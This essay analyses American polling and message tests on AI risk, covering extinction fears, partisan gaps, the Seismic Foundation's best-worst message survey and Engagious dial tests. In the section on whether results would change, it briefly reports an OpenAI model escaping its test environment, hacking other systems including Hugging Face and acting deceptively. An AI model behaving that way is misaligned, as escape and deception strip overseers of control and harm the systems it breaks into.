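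Few members of the public seem to want AI developed quickly so that they can live for centuries, though this is the strongest selfish argument for speed. The argument should appeal most to old people, but in YouGov's poll only 18% of adults aged 45 and over said AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 28% of younger adults. Majorities in every age group said it was advancing too quickly.

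Older people may want a longer life but doubt that AI will give them one. When Engagious tested an optimistic script, participants doubted many of its claims about health and longevity. People can expect better drugs from AI and still not believe they will live to a thousand. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned about jobs, and reports that they want to slow development rather than stop it.

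Support for safety rules is an even poorer guide to people's motives. Engagious found that participants backed six proposed measures, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A parent who wants safer chatbots could vote for the same law as someone who fears extinction.

### How many people fear for human survival?

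Pollsters have asked about extinction in several ways, with very different results. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that most Americans already believed AI could threaten civilization. Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same title as the one in March, found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 38% of them very concerned.

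The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll that Public First conducted for Politico two weeks earlier. In it, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this kind: 17% said AI was almost certain to be such a danger, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

Far fewer people accept stronger statements. When YouGov asked about Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

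| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI could threaten civilization | 61% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | Everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence | 22% |
| The Argument (Jain), May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico (The Express Tribune), September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
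| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Differences in wording probably explain most of the spread. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can truthfully say both that she is concerned about it and that it isn't likely. Fear of extinction also isn't limited to AI. In a separate survey, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that some technology would end the human race.

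None of these questions separates a person's own death from humanity's. In Yudkowsky's statement, "everyone" clearly includes the respondent, but the statement is a prediction, and people can agree with it for any reason or none.

Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of those who fear for human survival may therefore be imagining a war or an attack that they or their families might live through, rather than a machine that kills everyone.

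The answers differ by party. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Extinction would kill both groups, and presumably both value their lives about equally, so the difference probably comes from whom they believe.

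In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 25% thought extinction from AI was likely but did not rank AI that highly. One would expect people who believed this to rank it higher, whether they feared for themselves or for everyone else. Perhaps some thought extinction was centuries away or that politicians couldn't prevent it. Others may not have believed it in the way they believe ordinary predictions, such as that their rent will go up. Coleman and colleagues found a similar gap between how concerned people are about extinction in general and how much they prioritize it.

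### Choosing the best and worst of eighteen messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the Seismic Foundation, which wants to build public pressure for AI regulation, of which dangers would make people act. The foundation surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It had written three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

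Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message three or four times. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least, and around zero if they pick it equally often as each. Unlike rating each message separately, this method prevents people from calling all of them very important.

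Of the six themes, jobs did best on average, and children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The scores are only relative. Someone who finds all eighteen messages alarming, and would sign a petition because of any of them, must still call one the least compelling every time. The test shows that messages about extinction persuade people less than messages about jobs do. It can't establish that the extinction messages "fail to mobilize concern or action", as Trippenbach and colleagues conclude. It also measures what people find compelling in a survey, without requiring them to act.

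Three messages are also a small sample for judging a whole theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. Still, existential risk scored low across so many groups that one clumsy sentence is unlikely to be the cause, and the result agrees with Clearer Thinking's survey from the same month.

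### Did death anxiety sink the extinction messages?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result. The first, from terror management theory, is that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may get attention, but people then push it away because it reminds them of their own death. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth and so find forecasts of rapid AI progress unrealistic. The third is that people engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own experience, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

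If the first explanation is right, extinction messages fail because people fear for themselves. Someone who looks away from a warning may be more frightened of dying than someone who reads it calmly. A low score would then not mean that people are indifferent to their own deaths.

But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI. Their own results also fit the idea poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction remind people of death too, yet they did better than messages about extinction. The theme of children also owed some of its force to death, since people in focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots.

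In an experiment within Clearer Thinking's survey, half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, while the rest also read a longer description. The longer description of superintelligence ended with a warning that it could end all life on Earth. If vivid reminders of death made people avoid thinking about the subject, the longer descriptions might have lowered their concern. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among people who read them, on a scale from 0 to 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. This average covers all 16 problems, so it could hide a drop for superintelligence.

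Lack of personal experience seems the better explanation. It accounts for the success of jobs, children and weapons as topics, since people know all three from their lives or from history. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves use it to explain how *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, could change minds with a story about mass death at a time when millions of people remembered bombed cities.

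### Are jobs and children selfish themes?

Self-interest does not seem to explain why the themes of jobs and children succeeded. People aged 65 and over, particularly those with adult children, responded most strongly to both. Most Americans of that age have retired, so they are unlikely to have been worrying about their own careers. Some were probably worrying about their children's careers, which is concern for loved ones rather than for themselves.

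Among people who weren't parents, the second-best theme was children. Some of them may have had nieces or nephews, or planned to have children. Trippenbach and colleagues also say that child safety appeals across party lines. For many people, then, the theme draws on concern for strangers' children, a common form of altruism.

People seem to worry less about relationships with AI when children aren't involved. In Clearer Thinking's survey, bonds between people and AI companions ranked fifteenth out of 16 problems. In an earlier Seismic survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

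Focus group participants cared deeply about employment, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Retraining is the self-interested response, since a new qualification protects a worker whatever the government decides. If the jobs messages do bring people into politics, it may be by making them think of workers in general rather than their own jobs.

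Seismic's five-country survey, from June 2025, suggests that the public contains people with quite different motives. Researchers sorted respondents into twenty groups by their attitudes, and Trippenbach and colleagues single out two as good audiences for campaigns:

- "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people, use AI a lot and focus on themselves and their families. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.
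- "World Guardians", about 31 million people, think their own jobs are fairly safe. They are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations.

The second group is the best evidence in these surveys that some people worry about AI mainly for the sake of others, because its members expect relatively little harm to their own work but are worried anyway. They also tend to be older, richer and more politically active than average, and the researchers selected them partly because they were already concerned, so they don't represent the public as a whole. Worrying about future generations' prospects is also different from fearing human extinction.

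### Would the test come out the same now?

Seismic ran its test before the events of 2026. In July and August, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) described what happened when a frightening example became available. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part. Engagious ran two rounds with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

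The first script argued that people should fear a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full story emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the famous names with this story. Most participants had never heard it, and many were horrified. Warnings that had seemed like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

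This counts against the idea that people can't bear to think about an AI catastrophe. If fear of death made them dismiss the danger, a more believable danger should have made them more defensive. Instead they listened, and started talking about *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This is what one would expect if they had dismissed the danger because they lacked a real example.

However, Engagious doesn't report scores or the number of participants, and it changed other things between the rounds. The second script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which did much better. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the Hugging Face story.

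National polls suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. YouGov described concern as rising quickly in September. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, Americans were about as likely to want the government to keep AI under human control as to want it to protect workers. A year earlier, jobs had come well ahead of extinction in Seismic's test.

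That comparison is suggestive at best, because the Associated Press-NORC respondents rated each goal separately and could call both extremely important, while Seismic made people choose. "Human control" also covers much more than preventing extinction. The share of people who see some danger to humanity may have changed little. It was 61% in a 2023 Reuters poll and 63% in a 2026 Politico poll, though the questions differed. The change in 2026 may instead be in how real the danger feels to people who already thought it possible.

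Extinction messages would probably do better today than they did in October 2025, at least if they were paired with a real incident, but it is doubtful that they would do better than messages about jobs or children. Engagious recommends starting with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and only then moving to loss of control. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver interviewed for the Associated Press story, mentioned *The Terminator* too, but his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own.

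### What a good message reveals about motive

A message test shows what moves people who haven't yet joined a campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues think those who have already joined are different. They write, as members of the AI safety community, that "we were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and suggest that people in this community are unusually able to think about death and still work effectively. If they are right, the activists joined because of the message that ranked last with the public. But they offer no data on this, and "mortal danger" could mean danger to oneself or to everyone.

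The test also didn't compare a threat to the listener with a threat to humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the existential theme as "diffuse or long-term", which fits extinction in 2150 but doesn't fit Alexander's warning about "you and everyone you know" well. To learn which version works better, researchers would have to keep the danger and its date the same and change only the victims. The earlier message tests that MacAskill reported don't answer the question either, because they left out AI.

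Campaigners' messages are no guide to what they fear. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children, but one of their aims is to reduce the risk of catastrophe. They hope that public anger over chatbots and lost jobs will lead to laws on safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could later help against more extreme dangers.

They admit that the plan could stall at shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots. MacAskill has a similar worry about alliances between people with different aims. A father who joined a campaign to keep his daughter away from AI companions might reasonably leave once the law did that, even if the risk of extinction had not changed.
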